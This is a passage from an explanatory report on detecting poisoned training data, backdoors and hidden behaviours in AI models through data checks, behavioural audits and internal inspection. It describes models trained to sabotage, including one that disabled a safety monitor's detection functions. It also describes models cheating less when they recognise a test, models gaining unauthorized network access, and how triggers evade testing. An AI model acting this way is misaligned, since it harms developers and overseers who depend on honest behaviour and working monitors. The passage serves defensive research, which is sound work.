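Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest, so the developer does not have to specify what makes an example bad. It usually works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text. Texts with similar content get similar numbers.

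Activation clustering groups examples that a model represents with similar numbers. A small, tight group apart from the others may be poisoned, so someone reads the examples in it. The original version used the activations of a model trained on the suspect data, which gave the method its name. If the developer uses embeddings from a separate model instead, they can run the check before training begins.

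Another method, called spectral signatures, works as follows:

1. Subtract the average embedding from every example's embedding.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
4. Read or remove the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose 990 ordinary examples have an average position of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction, and 10 poisoned ones lie at 20 in one of those directions. The average of all 1,000 is then 0.2 in that direction. The poisoned examples raise the variance there from 1 to about 5, so step 2 finds that direction. Each poisoned example scores 19.8², or about 392, while a typical ordinary one scores about 1. If the poisoned examples lay at 1 instead of 20, they would hardly change the variance and their scores would look ordinary.

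Both methods find unusual examples, which may not be harmful. A few dozen recipes in a dataset of computer code would stand out more than code with a subtle security flaw. The 250 bad examples in the vendor's batch would have to lie about 14 standard deviations from the rest to contribute as much variance as all the ordinary examples together.

Draganov and colleagues also made poisoned datasets that none of the data filters they tested, including these two, could reliably clean. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a separate stress test at Anthropic, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model.

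### Forecasting what a dataset will do

Some harm comes from a pattern across many examples, as with the harmless personal details that together matched Hitler's biography. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could predict the effect of training on a dataset by reading it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each combination, the AI estimated the chance that training would make that failure significantly more common.

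The main score was the chance that the forecaster would rate a randomly chosen case with the failure as riskier than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that simply gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so an AI judge's general opinion of a dataset was little help in predicting the failure.

A more structured method scored 0.80. It combined four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure had appeared in earlier training runs
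- how consistently the dataset pushed towards it
- how strongly the dataset pushed towards any failure at all
- how often the model already failed before training

An AI agent estimated the second and third by searching the dataset and reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples. On a balanced set of cases, the method was right 69.7 per cent of the time.

That is accurate enough to decide which datasets deserve a closer look, but not to approve one. Accuracy would probably also be lower on the vendor's batch. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into ordinary data, the harmful ones made up at least 10 per cent of the total, so a reader of 150 examples would see about 15 or more. In the vendor's batch, the same reader would have only about an even chance of seeing any of the 250 harmful examples.

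The same signals helped a classifier find harmful examples that it missed without them. Removing the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations, usually made models choose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice tests. Removing them had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations, which are closer to how people use a model.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a model's internals to describe a preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training on this data moves the model towards answers like the chosen ones. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, such as refusing a request.

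One version of their method has five steps:

1. Record which features appear in the chosen and rejected answers.
2. Group features that tend to appear together.
3. Group pairs of answers about similar subjects, ignoring which answer was chosen.
4. For each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features appears in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, then subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset.
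5. Keep only results that point the same way in both halves of the data.

For example, suppose that among pairs about dangerous requests, signs of refusal appear in 30 per cent of chosen answers and 50 per cent of rejected ones, a difference of −20 points. In the rest of the dataset, the figures are 10 and 8 per cent, a difference of +2 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −22 points, which suggests that a model trained on the dataset would learn to comply with dangerous requests in particular.

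Bhalla and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in Dolci, a widely used open dataset. After training on it, an 8-billion-weight Llama model was less resistant to harmful requests, as were three other models of up to 70 billion weights. The researchers do not suggest that anyone planted the examples. A developer that chose Dolci to make its model more helpful, and would have rejected those examples had it seen them, would have made a harmful approved change by accident.

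The method's predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much different groups of features changed during training. A second version, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent. It looks for much rarer patterns, often in about 0.1 per cent of the data, which would be 52 examples in the vendor's batch. It found that Dolci rewarded both flattering answers to people with speculative ideas about physics and made-up web links in answers about sensitive subjects.

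Removing such examples does not always remove the behaviour. When the researchers filtered out one type of objectionable fan fiction, training on the remaining data still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a larger collection of similar stories in the data for an earlier stage of training.

### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for every example in the vendor's batch would take 52,000 training runs, so researchers use approximations.

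A common approximation uses gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of an answer. In the earlier toy model with two weights, the gradient of the good tax answer was (2, 1) and the gradient of the harmful answer was (1, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. Because this score is positive, training on the tax answer makes the harmful answer more likely. An example with a gradient of (0, 3) would score −3, and training on it would make the harmful answer less likely.

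Attribution calculates this score for every training example and ranks the examples by it. Investigators can then read the top few hundred instead of a random sample. But the score describes one small step, and a real run takes many steps, with the weights changing throughout. With billions of weights, the gradients also take a lot of computation and storage.

Attribution also needs a trained model and a known fault. Chen and colleagues describe tracing failures to their source and filtering out the examples as slow and expensive, and they propose forecasting as a way to avoid some of that work. Attribution would have been of little use to a developer that had not yet noticed its model's odd behaviour, though it could later help identify which vendor's examples to remove.

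### Batches that are safe only apart

A developer may check and approve each vendor's batch separately, then train on the mixture. This assumes that batches that are harmless alone are harmless together. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned data had little effect by itself but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data of a similar kind.

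The researchers' simplest example was a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on data that included mislabelled digits, all with the same small mark. The network then misread 9.8 per cent of marked digits of the kinds it had only seen labelled correctly. When they added ordinary, correctly labelled digits to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5 per cent.

The likely reason is that the original data was ambiguous. The wrong label always appeared with both the mark and certain kinds of digit, so the network could learn to predict it from either. The clean data paired those kinds of digit with the right labels, so only the mark still predicted the wrong label. A language model trained on the suspect data alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time on prompts that resembled that data. Training on a mixture raised the rate to 15.7 per cent, with little change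 on ordinary prompts.

The language models were small and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves, so the effect may be weaker or rarer in commercial training. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the task and format of the poisoned data. A developer that buys the same kind of work from two vendors would have closely matched data.

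Such an effect would also make it harder to tell which vendor was responsible. If the developer left out one batch at a time, removing either of the two would weaken or eliminate the backdoor, so the honest vendor's batch would look as suspicious as the other.

A developer can deal with part of the problem by running its trial training on the final mixture as well as on each batch. Apertus's fine-tuning text came from 32 sources, which form 496 possible pairs, but the developer needs to test only the combination it uses, and to repeat the test whenever a source changes. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a vendor's standard template, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

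### Where content checks are worth the effort

Content checks are most reliable at catching careless work. If 5 per cent of a batch is spam and a reader recognizes 80 per cent of it, reading 100 examples gives a 98 per cent chance of finding some. Such a check might well have alerted Scale AI's customers, if any of the spam reached them.

A filter that misses many poisoned examples can still be useful against deliberate poisoning. For example, a filter that caught 60 per cent of 200 poisoned traces would leave 80, too few to plant a reliable backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' tool-using agent. But the developer could not rely on this, because it would not know how many poisoned traces the data originally contained.

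Developers can also use a content check to decide what to test. The description of the Dolci dataset gave Bhalla and colleagues a reason to ask a model trained on it about speculative physics. Standard benchmarks might not have prompted anyone to do so.

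## Testing behaviour before and after a change

A behavioural check tests what a changed system does, usually by comparing it with the previous version. It can reveal harm that no one could find by reading the training data, such as a trait passed on through lists of numbers. The four main kinds developers use are regression suites, differential tests, open-ended audits and staged releases.

### Regression suites

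A regression suite is a set of tests that a developer runs on every new version to check that known behaviours have not got worse. The 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues sent to a model before and after fine-tuning would work as one. Suites tend to grow after accidents, because a company that has released a sycophantic model, or a coding agent that loses its reasoning after an idle hour, can add a test for that fault.

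Large test suites produce false alarms because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a developer runs 200 tests and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about ten will fail even if the update changed nothing. Repeating the failed tests on fresh samples, and counting only those that fail again, reduces this to about one false alarm in every two updates. But if a test detects a real decline 60 per cent of the time, it will detect it in both runs only 36 per cent of the time.

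Fixed tests also become less reliable over time. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to such benchmarks leak into academic papers and blog posts, where a model can come across them during the test. A model may then score well only because the answers were available.

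### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

In differential testing, the developer gives the old and new versions the same prompts and compares their responses. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 30. If the developer had given each version a different set of prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

Testing both versions on the same prompts shows the developer which results changed. Suppose 18 prompts fail in both versions, 2 fail only in the old one and 12 fail only in the new one. If the update made no difference, each of the 14 prompts that failed in just one version would be equally likely to fail in either, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. Reusing the prompts therefore gives much stronger evidence of a decline than running the same number of tests with different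 prompts for each version.

A differential test can also find changes that nobody was looking for, because the developer doesn't have to define a failure in advance. For example, comparing word counts across two versions of ChatGPT might have revealed the increase in mentions of goblins. Unintended changes are hard to pick out, though, because a new version usually answers almost every prompt a little differently, and many of the differences are intended.

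*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* observes that earlier methods of comparing a fine-tuned model with its base failed to isolate the unusual differences an auditor is looking for. One of its two proposals is to amplify the differences between the scores the two models give to each possible next token. If the base model gives a word a probability of 0.1 per cent and the fine-tuned model gives it 1 per cent, the word would rarely appear in ordinary answers from either. Amplification favours words whose probability has risen by a large ratio, so the text is more likely to show what the training changed.

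### What a clean result means

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer that sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

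The last column of the table shows how many failures a day this still allows in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These bounds assume that the tests resemble real use, are independent and are scored reliably. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording the same 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 tests. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound for 10,000 clean tests doubles to 0.06 per cent.

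A developer can learn more from each test prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad answer than by recording whether it did so once. Anthropic has published a method that uses small test sets to forecast rare behaviours after deployment. Like the 3/*n* rule, such a forecast depends on future prompts resembling the tested ones.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a provider gives the new version to a small share of users, monitors the results, and then either extends the release or rolls back to the old version. This tests the new version on far more prompts than a developer could run itself, and the prompts come from real users.

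Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Ten thousand tests before release would have about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it. In a service with 100 million daily conversations, a 1 per cent release covers a million and produces about ten faults a day. A full release would produce about 1,000 a day, so the staged release also limits the harm while the provider looks for the problem.

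Ten faults a day are easy to overlook. If one in 100 affected users complains, the provider will receive about one complaint every ten days. An automatic monitor that caught every fault but also wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of other conversations would flag about 1,010 conversations a day in the staged group, compared with the 1,000 expected from the old version. The daily count normally varies by about 32 by chance, so it would take around 40 days for the extra flags to add up to twice the normal variation in the total over that period.

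Reading the flagged conversations would be much faster. At one minute each, a day's flagged conversations would take about 17 hours to read, and they would include the ten faults. But this works only if the provider already has a monitor that flags this kind of fault and privacy rules allow staff to read the conversations.

A staged release can also miss harm that takes time to appear. If a coding model inserts a security flaw that nobody discovers for six months, the results from a week of monitoring will look normal.

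### Why a backdoor defeats the 3/*n* rule

The failure rate of a model with a backdoor is roughly *t* × *h*, where *t* is the share of prompts that contain the trigger and *h* is the chance of harm when it is present. If no test prompt contains the trigger, *t* is zero during testing, and the model can pass any number of tests even if *h* is 100 per cent. The 3/*n* rule still correctly bounds the failure rate for prompts like those in the test, but not the failure rate when someone who knows the trigger uses it.

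Random testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger that is a meaningless string, because even five tokens have too many combinations to try. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no feasible amount of such testing can find certain backdoors.

A developer is more likely to find the trigger by testing if it is a recognizable situation, such as work for a particular government. The developer could list 50 organizations and 40 kinds of task, giving 2,000 combinations. To be confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in each, it would need 300 tests per combination with no failures, or 600,000 in all. That is expensive but possible, and the tests could find the trigger only if the list included the right situation. The trigger may also appear in real traffic during a staged release, but the person who knows it can wait until the release is complete.

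### Open-ended audits

An open-ended audit begins without a fixed list of failures to look for. The auditor talks to the model, notices something odd and follows it up. OpenAI's expert testers did this informally before GPT-4o was released. But Anthropic says that far more behaviours could matter than researchers can test by hand, so it has started using AI auditors.

Its best-known auditing tool is Petri. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that an independent nonprofit took over its development in May 2026. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* outlines how it works:

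1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which describe a situation or a suspicion to explore.
2. An auditor model turns them into a realistic scenario and holds a conversation of several turns with the target model.
3. The auditor also simulates the tools the target tries to use, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores each transcript against a fixed set of criteria.

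Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. A developer can run the same scenarios on the old and new versions of a model, but the conversations will diverge because the auditor responds to what each version does.

### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers can test how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

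The fourth team's failure is only weak evidence about the value of access, since its members might have failed anyway. Still, the result is encouraging for a developer checking its own approved change, because the developer has the weights and the vendor's data. A customer who uses the model through a commercial service has only the kind of access the fourth team had. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs rarely detected a secret loyalty that appeared only in particular circumstances.

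Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They started with a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work, and trained three models from it to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The exercise also included two benign models, and all five scored similarly on benchmarks of general ability.

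Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who normally performs this role in Anthropic's audits, had two hours to classify the models using the results. He correctly identified all five. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

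On its own, the auditing agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it left this out of its overall reports, and the other two saboteurs' average scores were similar to those of the benign models. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, but Bowman also found clear examples of sabotage in all three saboteurs, which is better evidence than the classification alone. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the exercise harder than a normal audit. It was easier in other ways, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose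 sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. An auditor might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which their agents have not done well.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could name up to ten suspected behaviours each time. With ordinary conversation alone, its list included the right behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. With the best tools, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, it did so more than half the time. Tools that read the model's internals had mixed results. The training method also greatly affected how hard a model was to audit.

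The investigator easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every answer, such as flattery. It often missed those that depended on context, because its conversations never triggered them. One model, for instance, praised researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The investigator discovered this after it had the model write the user's side of conversations too. Some of the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic, and reusing their messages triggered the praise. This method won't expose every trigger, but it can produce situations that the auditor had not considered.

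Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigation. The investigator often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, and it sometimes followed false leads. Developers should therefore measure how often the whole audit succeeds, not just whether each tool works.

### Models that recognize tests

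A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical need. They used the same kind of score as Chen and colleagues used for their forecasts, so guessing would give 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly would give 1.

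The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The measurement is somewhat biased, because all the models rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues also point out that answers to a direct question show what a model can recognize, not whether it would think about this unprompted.

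Anthropic has looked for signs that recognising a test affects what a model does. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews audit transcripts, and a judge scores how strongly the signs of test awareness are connected to a choice the model makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to indicate a connection, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

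A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34 to 7 per cent when a line added to the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one environment.

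This complicates comparisons between versions. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less than its predecessor without the added line and 46 points less with it, so a developer that used an obvious test would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of two. A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, because it may take more risks if it believes that nothing in the scenario is real.

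The 3/*n* rule is also less reliable when a model can recognize tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 43 per cent of 10,000 tests, only the other 5,700 clean results are informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.03 to about 0.05 per cent. The results could be much less informative than this calculation suggests, because dramatic scenarios, such as an opportunity to disable a safety monitor, may be both the most important and the easiest to recognize.

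A model may recognize a test without saying so, as Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of tests therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognizes them.

Developers can make tests more realistic. Anthropic's Dish, an add-on for Petri, uses the system prompt and surrounding software of a real deployment. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. This also makes a good differential test, since the old version's answer is available for comparison. But the rest of the conversation is still in the style of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues found that this style still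 affected whether a transcript looked like a test even after they replaced the last nine messages.

### Harm that nobody thought to test for

Even a realistic test covers only what its designers include. OpenAI's release process for GPT-4o had no test for sycophancy, and tests can leave gaps just as easily when a company knows exactly what it is looking for.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests that might have had internet access. The search left out another set of transcripts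 from tests that also had access. Staff noticed this in August while preparing transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The wider search is much better evidence, mainly because it did not depend on staff remembering which tests could have gone online.

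Developers can estimate how many problems their tests have missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all the failures, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered.

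This estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because they will find and miss the same failures. Two AI auditors built on the same model may well have this problem. Users are more varied, which is one reason they noticed the faults in Claude and GPT-4o that the companies had missed in testing.

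## Examining weights and activations

Behavioural tests can miss a backdoor if they never supply its trigger, but the model's weights must still encode the response to that trigger. An internal check looks for signs of that response in the weights or in the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it runs.

Internal checks rely on comparisons, for instance with an earlier checkpoint, the same model on other prompts, or models known to be clean.

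### Activations before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing compares a model before and after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a version that needs no knowledge of the fine-tuning data:

1. Run the old and new models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations in each model's middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
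3. Subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the differences.
4. Find the words that the average difference most resembles.
5. Add a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, which exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after being trained on lists of numbers. The fourth step produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fifth, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

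The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and others to give bad advice or hide a secret word. When the agent could also send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions, it identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the internal results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

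The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can fit the examples better by shifting its activations towards baking, regardless of the text it is processing. Mixing in unrelated text weakens this shift. In tests on three small models, adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably name even the subject of the fine-tuning data. The broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant left little or no trace.

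The vendor's batch of 52,000 examples has 207 ordinary examples for every bad one, so this method would probably reveal the batch's main subject, which the developer already knows, and miss the 250 bad examples. The 91 per cent figure also comes without a false-alarm rate, because all 33 models had something for the agent to find.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used model diffing to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features, then compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data.

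"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" tested whether the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning affected behaviour. Strengthening some of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm.

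The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the models fine-tuned on incorrect answers from those fine-tuned on correct ones. This somewhat overstates how well the feature works, because the team chose it using some of the same misaligned models. But the feature also became more active in a model that had been trained to cheat on coding problems and had scored zero on the main behavioural test.

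The feature could also serve as an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activity rose substantially once 5 per cent of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still about zero. Five per cent of the vendor's batch would be 2,600 examples, ten times as many as were actually bad. The experiments do not show whether the feature would respond to so few bad examples.

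A developer might find such a feature without suspecting misalignment. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. Someone who looked up what those 100 features represent could have noticed them. Unfamiliar kinds of harm might be harder to recognize. The team also did not test whether the later step, which links a feature to behaviour, works without a test that elicits the harm.

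### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A developer can build one by averaging the activations from each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (3, 1) for bad behaviour and (1, 2) for normal behaviour. The difference is (2, −1). To score a new case, the developer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the difference and adds the results. Activations of (3, 0) score 6 and activations of (1, 3) score −1. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two averages' scores, would flag only the first.

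Researchers have tested probes on "sleeper agents", experimental models with a planted backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Some probes were trained on general contrasts, with no information about the backdoor's trigger. A developer could, for example, contrast statements in which the model admits doing something dangerous with statements in which it denies this.

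These probes detect what a model is currently doing, so they are unlikely to react until the trigger appears. Before release, they have the same problem as behavioural tests, because testers don't know which prompt to try. They are more useful as monitors in a running service, where someone may eventually use the trigger. According to the paper, the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors designed to evade a known probe.

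Finding a feature inside a model that detects a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

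### Microsoft's scanner

A company that downloads a model may have neither the earlier checkpoint nor the training data. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for this situation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model tends to memorize its poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them.
- The trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of others. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output also becomes more predictable.
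- Part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different text-generation settings.
2. Find strings of characters that recur in the output.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions, and score it by its effect on attention, predictability and the usual answer. Keep the best ten.
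4. Check whether any of the ten makes the model behave very differently.

The scanner measures predictability using entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces the same sentence causes a similar drop.

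The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed the other six models because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten.

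None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. The last step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Users can search for a trigger without knowing what harm it causes, but to confirm another kind of backdoor they would have to devise a suitable measure.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a commercial service cannot use it. The company has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the method.

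*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that the first step would give the later steps little they could use. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

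### TrojAI

The largest organized test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues describe a series of competitive rounds in which government test teams planted backdoors, or "trojans", in models and released reference datasets. The test teams then evaluated the research teams' detectors on withheld data, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classifiers, language classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and, later, large language models.

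The teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had reference models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that triggers it. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models.

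Both methods had trouble with new kinds of model. A detector that worked on images often failed on text until its developers substantially reworked it. The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner avoids most of that search by getting the model to output likely candidates, which helps only if the model has memorized them.

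TrojAI also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to identify cows by the grass, which an attacker could exploit. A natural trojan would be a false alarm for an investigator looking for sabotage, but it could be a real problem for a developer checking an approved change, because the model has a fault its approvers did not know about.

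### A detector that flagged almost everything

Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on the agents they had built from backdoored base models. The detector subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions in which the weights changed. It then measures how strongly the model's activations line up with those directions on clean examples, which sets a normal range, and flags any later task that falls outside it.

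The detector caught every attack on the tool-using agent and the web agent. But it also flagged 97 per cent of the tool-using agent's harmless tasks and all of the web agent's, so it performed about the same as a detector that flags every task.

The examples that defined "normal" caused the problem. For the tool-using agent, these came mainly from a general collection of tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline-booking tasks looked suspicious. A developer with records of its agent's real work could calibrate the detector better, but would have to recalibrate it whenever that work changed.

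### What a developer can compare

A developer checking its own fine-tune has the previous checkpoint, the training data and a description of what the change was supposed to do. Outsiders usually have less, which limits the checks they can run.

| Check | What it needs besides the new weights | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | An earlier checkpoint | The developer, or anyone if both versions are public |
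| Persona features | An earlier checkpoint and a sparse autoencoder | Mainly the developer |
| Probe | Contrasting examples and access to live activations | Whoever runs the model |
| Microsoft's scanner | The tokenizer and other model files | Anyone who can download the model |
| Watch the Weights | The base model and clean examples of the model's real work | The developer, or a company that fine-tunes a public model |

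The developer could also fine-tune the previous checkpoint on a trusted batch of the same kind of data and compare the result with the model trained on the vendor's batch. Much of the ordinary effect of training should then cancel out, leaving a smaller difference to investigate. This would require a second training run, and a few hundred bad examples might still leave too faint a trace to detect.

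### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

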